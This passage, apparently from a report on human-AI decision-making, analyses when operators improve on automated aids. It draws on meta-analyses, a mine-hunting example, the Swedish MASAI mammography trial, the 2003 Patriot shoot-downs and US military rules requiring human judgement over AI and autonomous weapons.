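| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The result for creation tasks is based on 34 effect sizes and could be zero, though it is reliably better than the result for decision tasks. A mine-hunting aid supports a decision task, so the last two rows matter more to its designer. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate those rows with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on both. People sorting bird photographs scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging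 when to trust themselves, but they did not test this.

The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average poorly predicts how any one system will perform. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the average understates the potential for synergy because the participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical study ran for one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer had been right. Only ten of the 74 papers gave such feedback. Synergy averaged +0.12 in those ten and −0.17 in the rest, although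 the evidence for a difference was tentative.

The contrast between feedback and no feedback was sharper when the AI also explained its outputs. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (95 percent interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was +0.30, but that estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback while holding the rest constant, so Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational. If feedback does improve synergy, a mine-hunting crew gets only half of the feedback it needs, because only false alarms come to light. Operators could learn when to doubt an alarm, but not when to suspect that the aid has missed a mine.

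The 2024 analysis ends before most experiments with language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers the newer systems. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers per stage. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. Combinations of people and AI again performed better than people alone (effect size 0.53), and again performed worse than the better of the two alone (effect size 0.35, 95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

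Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most of this literature can't show whether the people were adding anything. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), for example, found that GPT-4o raised people's performance by an average of 24 percentage points over working without AI, and that the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. It also attributes part of the benefit to people's skill in questioning the model and checking its errors, which fits Berger's emphasis on learning.

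Better AI has therefore not removed the loss. In the newer set of studies, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work this way may have differed in other ways too.

### When an operator improves on the aid

The joint-accuracy formula makes it easier to see why a good machine is hard to improve on. Take a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error cost the same. With *p* again the aid's accuracy, *a* the acceptance rate and *c* the catch rate, the operator improves on the aid only if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *p*. Subtracting *pa* from both sides gives

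(1 − *p*)*c* > *p*(1 − *a*)

On the left are the aid's errors that the operator corrects, and on the right are the correct outputs that the operator spoils. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) gives

*c* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is now the odds that the aid is correct. The left-hand side is the operator's probability of overruling a wrong output divided by the probability of overruling a correct one. If the aid is right nine times for every time it is wrong, the operator must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a correct one.

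Suppose *p* is 0.90, *a* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.30. In a thousand cases the operator corrects 30 of the aid's 100 errors and spoils 45 of its 900 correct outputs. The pair is right in 88.5 percent of cases, which is worse than the aid alone. To help, the operator would have to catch more than 45 percent of the errors. The bar rises quickly as the aid improves:

| Aid's accuracy | Catch rate needed if operators accept 95% of correct outputs | Catch rate needed if they accept 99% |
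|---|---|---|
| 80% | above 20% | above 4% |
| 90% | above 45% | above 9% |
| 95% | above 95% | above 19% |
| 99% | impossible | above 99% |

Skitka's students, working with an aid that was right on 88 percent of events, did better than the aid alone by less than one event in a hundred. Given how often they accepted its correct advice and caught its errors, students and aid together beat the aid alone only when it is right on less than about 89 percent of events. If the aid is right on less than 77 percent, students do better unaided. Sharing the decision is therefore the best of the three arrangements only when the aid's accuracy is between those two figures.

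Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach an equivalent condition by another route and apply their framework to seven sets of clinical data. In each, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The combination beat both doctor and AI in three of the seven. Two of the larger sets show how little the catch rate means by itself:

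| | Knee scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| Doctors with AI | 77% | 80% |
| AI errors that doctors caught | 203 of 306 (66%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| Correct AI outputs that doctors rejected | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) |

The knee radiologists caught a far larger share of the AI's errors, but they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers, and this loss outweighed the gain.

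In all four sets where synergy failed, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors deferred to it too little. By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, doctors in the knee study held on to a wrong diagnosis against a correct AI 238 times, and abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 21 times. The other three sets show the same pattern. This doesn't fit the paper's explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Perhaps the doctors resisted the AI because they had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The AI was simulated in all four sets, which may also have mattered. A designer who assumed that the problem was automation bias would have trained these doctors to be more sceptical of the AI, which would have made the results worse.

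### When one error costs more than the other

A missed mine can sink a ship, while a false alarm wastes a trip by the disposal vehicle. To allow for this, let *k* be the average cost of the errors that the operator catches, divided by the average cost of the errors that the operator introduces. The operator now helps if

*k* × *c* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

In the first worked example, the operator caught 30 errors and introduced 45. That operator is worth having if the average error caught is more than 1.5 times as harmful as the average error introduced.

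When one kind of error is worse than the other, adding an operator can also do harm even if it raises accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 objects are mines, and that an aid flags 95 percent of the mines and 5 percent of the harmless objects. Alone, the aid misses five mines and raises 495 false alarms, so it is right 95 percent of the time. An operator then reviews everything it flags, dismissing 60 percent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5 percent of the real mines. Accuracy rises to 97.9 percent, but the number of missed mines rises from five to almost ten. If missing a mine is worse than making about sixty wasted trips, the navy should have sent the vehicle to every flagged object.

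An operator who searches the objects that the aid passed over might do the reverse. Finding two of the five missed mines while raising a hundred extra false alarms would lower accuracy by about one percentage point, and most captains would accept the trade. The navy can't choose between these arrangements until someone has decided how many wasted trips are acceptable to avoid missing one mine.

### A combination that worked: breast screening in Sweden

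Earlier software for reading mammograms had disappointed in clinics. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a newer system in ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022 researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the alternative:

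1. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists read the images before turning the marks on.
4. Radiologists recalled women in the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could send difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues, and the decision to recall always belonged to a radiologist.

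In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per thousand women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per thousand, without it. False positives were nearly equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with AI.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which the earlier screening may have missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12 percent reduction in interval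 cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 with AI and 93 without. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore showed that interval cancers did not rise by as much as a fifth, the limit set in advance, but not that they fell.

This is consistent with the pooled experiments, in which people using AI usually do better than people without it. MASAI made that comparison among radiologists, but it had no group in which the software decided alone. A separate prospective trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI both alone and with a radiologist. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. The intervals around these figures overlap, so one radiologist's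 contribution to detection could be anything from nothing to several percent.

The radiologists' clearest contribution in the MASAI trial was to dismiss the software's alarms. Among the first 80,000 women, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 recalls to the 861 that radiologists made. The recall figures cannot show how many of those 301 women had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

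At the other end of the scale, radiologists read 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, they would have read for about a hundred hours to find each cancer. A health service short of radiologists might reasonably stop reading these examinations, but it would have to accept missing those six cancers. Women may have reported symptoms of some of them themselves.

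In *AI Reads First*, the physician Blackstone (2026) cites the trial against radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork and leave the images to them, replying that "paperwork never missed a cancer". The trial supports letting software sort the images first, but not leaving the reading to software, because a radiologist still read every examination.

Part of the success may come from the feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing elsewhere. The advantage in detection rose from 20 percent among the first 80,000 women to 29 percent in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the system and trust it more as they saw what happened to the women they recalled. Chance could also explain the rise, since the first estimate was imprecise. Lång and colleagues warn that growing trust could later turn into overreliance. The trial involved one reading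 centre, one AI product and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, so a clinic with novices cannot count on the same results.

### Reasons to keep an operator anyway

The case for removing the operator is strong where the aid clearly outperforms the operator, as GPT-4 did in the diagnostic trial with 50 physicians. Some medical systems already work alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its readings. Among 900 patients, it detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of healthy people, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. Those who favor keeping the operator argue that average accuracy omits the most important considerations.

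Preventing rare catastrophes is a common reason for having an operator share the decision. Suppose an aid makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 outputs, and an operator catches 30 percent of disasters while rejecting 1 percent of correct outputs. The operator then rejects about 330 correct outputs for every disaster averted. That is worthwhile if each wrong rejection means a wasted trip and each disaster means a lost ship. But the 30 percent figure comes from experiments full of errors, and operators may catch fewer disasters on long watches in which almost nothing goes wrong. An operator may also cause the catastrophe, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The risk of catastrophe therefore justifies sharing the decision only if a trial has shown that operators catch the particular errors they are there to catch. Where designers can describe the disaster in advance, a fixed limit in the software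 may prevent it more dependably.

Unfamiliar conditions are a better reason to have an operator share the decision. An operator who accepts 95 percent of correct outputs and catches 30 percent of errors worsens the results of an aid that is 90 percent accurate, but would improve them if the aid's accuracy fell below about 86 percent. If the navy tested the aid over sand and the ship may have to work over rock, the operator can guard against such a drop. This works only if rock impairs the operator's performance less than the aid's, and if the operator's skill survives years of leaving the work to a machine. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they had begun using AI routinely.

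A programme also cannot count on operators to report that an aid has become unreliable. Clinicians can recognise when a single output contradicts what they see in a patient, but according to Sánchez, nobody noticed in routine use that the Epic sepsis model was badly calibrated.

The law can determine whether an operator must share the decision, regardless of accuracy. Lång and colleagues defend the radiologist's final say partly because it meets established legal requirements, whereas the legal position of software that reads alone is uncertain. A designer has to obey such a rule but shouldn't take it as evidence that the operator improves the decision. Where the law requires an operator, the designer should try to raise the ratio of wrong outputs overruled to correct ones overruled. The rules also differ between uses, as the eye-screening software shows.

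Of the reasons to share a decision with an operator, accountability is the easiest for designers to satisfy on paper, because adding an operator identifies someone to hold responsible. Sánchez notes that a clinician's own judgement belongs to an identified, licensed person, while responsibility for an algorithm's output is spread over its developers, the hospital and the user. But an operator who has four seconds per object and no view of the raw sonar image can't fairly answer for the result, and will probably accept nearly everything. Accountability alone did not improve the airline pilots' performance. The accountable person must have had the information and authority to decide otherwise. For a mine-hunting aid, that may be the officer who approved its use in a particular channel.

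Some people hold that a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is. Adding an operator meets this objection only if the operator actually makes the decision, and an operator who accepts every output does not.

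## Dividing tasks, authority and time between operator and machine

Operators can make a real decision only if they have a defined part of the work, the authority to do it and enough time. Designers settle these through function allocation, in which they assign each task, with the authority and responsibility for it, to an operator or a machine. Many programmes automate whatever the software can do and leave the rest to the crew, without ever allocating functions deliberately.

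### A procedure for allocating the work

Suppose that when the mine-hunting aid marks an object as a mine, the navy now lets it launch the disposal vehicle by itself unless the operator vetoes the launch within 20 seconds. A designer could check this arrangement in five steps.

1. List the tasks, including those that arise only when something goes wrong.
2. For each task, record who can do it, who has the authority to do it and who answers for the result.
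3. Look for mismatches between these entries.
4. Check every handover. Whoever takes over a task must know what has happened so far and have time to act on it.
5. Look for work that is missing from the list, especially monitoring the machine and coordinating with it.

Designers should draw up the list of tasks by watching and interviewing people at work. The National Academies report describes a deep-learning system that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Its developers learned which conditions made it fail only once it was in the clinics.

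Part of the record for the mine-hunting aid might look like this:

| Task | Who can do it | Who has authority | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark objects as mines or harmless | Aid; operator, more slowly | Aid | Operator |
| Launch the disposal vehicle | Aid or operator | Aid, unless the operator vetoes | Operator |
| Notice that sand has given way to rock | Operator | Nobody | Nobody |
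| Switch the aid off | Operator | Captain | Captain |
| Declare the channel clear | Captain, from the operator's log | Captain | Captain |

The operator is responsible for every classification but never looks at the objects that the aid passes over. Nobody is assigned to watch for changes in the seabed, although the aid's accuracy depends on the seabed. An operator who does notice a change must find the captain before switching the aid off, which could take longer than 20 seconds. The navy could fix the first problem by giving the operator time to check a sample of the passed-over objects, or by holding the officer who approved the aid for that channel responsible for what it misses.

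The fifth step is the easiest to neglect. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reviewed how the Army had handled the human side of its Patriot air-defence system. Hawley found that designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which tasks were left to the crew, whether operators could reasonably do them, how operators should train for them, and how all this would affect the reliability of the crew and hardware together. A designer can ask the same questions about each row of the table.

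AI adds to this leftover work. The National Academies committee warns that a neural network can struggle with data only slightly different from its training data, leaving people with unexpected new tasks. People may also have to watch for enemy attempts to fool the network.

### Stages, levels and their critics

The best-known scheme for deciding what to automate comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each stage to a different extent.

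| Stage | Example from the mine-hunting ship |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Filtering noise out of the sonar image |
| Analysing information | Estimating whether an object is a mine |
| Selecting an action | Choosing to send the vehicle or sail on |
| Carrying out the action | Launching and steering the vehicle |

Levels describe how much the machine does within a stage. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for decisions. At the first level, the person gets no help. At the fourth, the machine suggests one option. At the fifth, it acts if the person approves, and at the sixth, it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At the tenth, the machine decides everything and ignores the person. The navy's change moves the aid from the fourth level to the sixth.

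A designer using the scheme picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. The scheme makes it easier to notice, for example, that a programme could fully automate the analysis and still leave the choice of action to a person.

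Critics object that a scale running from human control to machine control implies that more of one means less of the other. A camera that sets its own focus and exposure can give the photographer more control over the picture. Another objection is that the levels describe who acts but not what each party needs from the other. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised part of the problem, stressing that automation changes human work as well as replacing it.

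Johnson and colleagues developed interdependence analysis to address the second objection. The analyst breaks each task into the abilities it requires and rates every party twice, once as the performer and once as a helper. A performer may be able to do the task fully, do it unreliably, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. A helper may be essential, may make the work more reliable or just faster, or may be unable to help. Wherever help is essential or useful, the analyst works out what the parties must be able to observe and predict about each other, and what they must be able to direct each other to do.

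For example, the aid's classifications over rock are unreliable, but the operator can make them more reliable by looking at the raw image. The designer therefore has to show that image, warn the operator when the seabed changes, and provide a way to overrule a batch of classifications. Choosing a level of automation would not have produced any of these requirements. However, the analysis takes a lot of work on a large system, and its ratings depend on how well the designers know what the machine and the crew can do.

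### What automation leaves for people

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that designers can't automate. These tend to be the hardest. The operator must also monitor a machine that was installed because it outperforms people, and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an understanding of the current situation, which is hard to develop quickly. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, where operators rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

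Giving people the hardest cases can still work, as it did in the Swedish breast-screening trial, where only the riskiest examinations went to a second radiologist. But those radiologists read images all day and had time to think. A sonar operator who has watched the aid work for six hours and suddenly has to classify an ambiguous object has neither advantage.

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues tested part of Bainbridge's argument by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant a higher level, a later stage or both. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

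More automation was associated with better performance when the machine worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). It was also associated with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Researchers call this overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. The evidence on awareness was mixed: of eleven experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

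The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though the second figure comes from at most six experiments. This suggests that the navy has just made the riskiest change to the mine-hunting aid by moving it from labelling objects to deciding on the launch.

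Tau measures whether results get better or worse, not by how much, so a designer still has to compare the sizes of the two effects. Suppose the extra automation raises accuracy by two percentage points when the aid works and lowers it by 30 when the aid fails. If all errors are equally serious, the change is a net benefit as long as the aid fails less than 2/32 of the time, or about 6 percent.

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, and did not find it. Defenders of the effect replied that the simulation and its measures were too limited to support that conclusion. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had questioned whether levels of automation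 can be used to predict performance in a complex system, because the behaviour of such systems emerges from many interactions. The dispute is unresolved, so a designer should treat the lumberjack effect as a reason to test breakdowns with real operators, not as a forecast of the results.

### How much time the operator has

Authority to veto a launch is of little use without enough time to exercise it. If the operator of the mine-hunting aid takes 5 seconds to notice the launch warning, 8 to understand what the aid has found and 3 to press the veto button, the veto takes 16 of the 20 seconds available, leaving 4 to spare.

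Those times are averages, and some responses will be slower. If the three times vary independently, with standard deviations of 2, 3 and 1 seconds, the total has a standard deviation of about 3.7 seconds. If the total is also normally distributed, the operator would be too late for about one in seven of the launches they wanted to stop. If two warnings arrive together, the operator finishes with the first after 16 seconds and has 4 seconds left for the second, which takes at least 11 to understand and act on. Designers should therefore allow time for slow responses and busy periods. If the window is too short, they can lengthen it or make the aid wait for approval. If the aid waits for approval, an inattentive operator delays the launch instead of allowing it.

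A similar calculation sets an upper limit on how many machines one person can supervise. Suppose the ship has several underwater vehicles, each of which runs for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. While one vehicle runs, the operator can serve three others, so the most they can handle is

60/20 + 1 = 4

Four vehicles take up all of the operator's time, because each 80-second cycle contains four 20-second visits. The limit also assumes that the vehicles need attention in perfect rotation. In practice two will need it at once, and one will have to wait. If the running and service times vary randomly (with exponential distributions) around the same averages, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 5 seconds per request with two vehicles, 12 with three and 21 with four. A waiting vehicle loses only time if it hovers, but it may hit a rock if it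 keeps moving.

Lost awareness lowers the limit further, because an operator returning to a vehicle has to work out where it is and what it was doing. If that adds 10 seconds to each visit, the maximum falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3 vehicles. The formula leaves out queues, radio calls and vehicles in trouble, so it can show that a staffing plan is impossible, but a plan that passes still needs a trial.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

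The Patriot air-defence system had two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fired only if an operator authorised it, and in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. These modes correspond to the fifth and sixth levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower airspace, where its software was more likely to misidentify what it tracked. In automatic mode, operators had few chances to influence the decision to fire. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it therefore issued guidance against using that mode.

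In the 1991 Gulf War, crews set the guidance aside and switched to automatic because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. According to Hawley, the apparent success left the Army overconfident, and it then reduced its crews' experience and training. Crews had also gradually moved from operating the system to supervising it, but their training still consisted largely of drills. In the Army's own account of its culture, which Hawley quotes, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

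The first aircraft lost in 2003 was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were too broad for the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, probably had no power, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace when they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

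The crew was meant to supply the context that the software lacked, but had no good source for it. A designer checking handovers would have found that the crew had little to compare the classification with beyond the same radar and the same faulty identification system.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. Which figure is right affects the remedy. The sonar operator in the earlier example needed 16 seconds to veto a launch. A trained missile crew would be faster, but they could hardly have consulted anyone in ten seconds, though they might have with a minute and a working data link. The British inquiry found that a short delay would probably have been enough, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

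After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

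The director understood the order as preparing the launchers, but because of the improvised check, it also removed the last obstacle to firing in the software. Separate controls for preparing and firing, or a reminder of the current mode, could have prevented this accident without requiring the director or the crews to distrust the machine.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but its operating philosophy poorly suited to the war. The largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq crews faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If every flight had passed all of the roughly 60 Patriot firing units, the software would have had almost 2.5 million chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, and two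 fatal mistakes would imply an error rate below one in a million. The true number of encounters was lower, but the Defense Science Board also put the possible number in the millions, and with that many encounters even very rare errors become likely.

### What the Army changed

After the second loss, the Air Force first changed who had authority to fire. Patriot units could no longer fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this was often impractical against ballistic missiles because there was too little time to ask, and that the rule went untested only because, by luck, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

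Slower changes followed, and in 2004 the U.S. Army reported that it had altered hardware, software and procedures. It also tried a fire coordination centre at battalion level, similar to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to question the system's classifications.

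Hawley observed the field test of the new software and the coordination centre in 2006 and found that mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so it was hard to tell how much of the problem came from the design. A decade later, Hawley wrote that training had not become substantially longer and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

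The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that operators should have real control but doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a fast automated system, and he calls that expectation unreasonable in many respects. He also defends automatic operation against a large missile salvo, which would overwhelm people. Both are right about different parts of the problem. More operator control could have helped the Tornado if the Patriot crew had a minute to decide. If they had ten seconds, the better remedies were narrower classification criteria, which the British inquiry favoured, or the protected return routes that the Defense Science Board proposed, because planners can decide on these days in advance.

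The scope of an investigation affects which of these remedies it identifies. According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with doctrine, training and flight-route planning. An allocation record covering only the two people in the van would have omitted most of these factors.

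### Teammate or tool?

Some researchers want designers to treat AI as a member of the team. The National Academies report, written for the US Air Force, uses the term "human-AI team" throughout and calls for research on how such teams cope when events go beyond what the AI can handle. Thinking of operator and machine as a team leads designers to consider how each covers for the other. They would then plan what the operator does when the seabed turns to rock, which a list of the mine-hunting aid's normal duties might omit.

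Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues that AI should be a powerful tool under human control. In his view, calling AI a "teammate" encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or sensing what people can't. The term also blurs responsibility, because a machine can't answer for a mistake the way a human teammate can. Shneiderman wants high levels of both human control and automation, and rejects the idea that designers must trade one for the other.

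Those who see the machine as a teammate can argue that team members need not be equals. An explosives-detection dog has abilities its handler lacks and compensates for the handler's weaknesses, but it is not accountable for the outcome. Those who see the machine as a tool can still plan for mutual support without calling it a teammate, as interdependence analysis does. Filling in the allocation table resolves much of the dispute. An AI system can appear under "who can do it", and people can delegate limited authority to it, but only people and organisations belong under "who answers for it".

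US Army Cyber Command mixes the two approaches. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that the command gives each AI agent the same work role as a human and that the agents check in with the human team daily. A governance board decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised, and for now people oversee all of the work. The command says that an agent finished in two days what had taken a support officer six months. An officer working at the old pace could not check that much work in two days, so the board will also have to decide how much of it people should check.

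The simulated drone strikes suggest that the label "teammate" may matter less than either side supposes, since people deferred to a talking humanoid only slightly more often than to a text box. Researchers could test whether the word affects operators by giving two groups the same aid, calling it a teammate for one and a tool for the other, and measuring how often each group catches the aid's mistakes.

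## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be tested

An allocation table can give the operator authority to switch the machine off. Testing whether operators can switch it off in time requires a standard precise enough for a system to fail. The US military's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, are not that precise. They state that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers tests of AI with real users in realistic conditions, requires testers to evaluate all five but sets no pass mark for any of them.

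### Which principles depend on the operator

The manual's glossary defines each principle. The requirements in the last column are invented examples of statements a tester could work with.

| Principle | Definition, in short | Does the test need an operator? | A requirement a system could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People and AI exercise appropriate judgement and care | Yes | The officer approving the mine-hunting aid for a channel can name the seabeds it was tested on |
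| Equitable | The AI is fair and unbiased | Mostly no | A camera system's false-alarm rates for two groups of people differ by less than one percentage point |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit | Partly | Operators can find the age of the data behind any output within ten seconds |
| Reliable | The AI is consistent and accurate within well-defined uses | Mostly no | The aid finds at least 95 percent of mines over sand |
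| Governable | The AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and there is a way to deactivate it | Partly | Operators disengage the aid in time when it fails |

Equity, like reliability, depends mainly on the machine, and testers can measure bias by running recorded data through the software. But if operators dismiss alerts about one group more readily than alerts about another, the combined decisions are biased even when the software isn't. The original wording of the equity principle required "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. A developer could satisfy that wording without removing the bias.

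Auditors and operators need different things from traceability. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, recounts that early in the war with Iran US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Whether or not software proposed the target, a person who sees only the label cannot know how old it is. A complete log would help investigators afterwards, but the person approving the strike needs to see the label's date on the screen.

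The manual's section on human-machine integration is closer to a testable requirement than the principles are. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it performs outside its expected range, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. But the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes the language models that NOTUS says help troops identify likely targets.

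### Three rules that require human judgement

The best-known military rule is the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012. The current public version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every case.

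The choice of "judgment" over "control" was deliberate. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote the US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if they were "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". The experiments on overreliance support this point. But the wording also lets designers and commanders exercise judgment in advance, so a weapon that selects its own targets once activated can comply. Such a weapon must stop or ask for more human input only when it can't complete an engagement as its operators intended.

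The directive requires senior review of a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need, according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. Congress must now receive notice of any waiver, with the reasons for it, within 30 days, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. A mine-hunting aid that only labels sonar contacts would fall outside it, and so might software that recommends targets for people to approve. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such recommendations, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

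The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department until 3 September to update it, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and does not use the phrase "human judgment". A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement.

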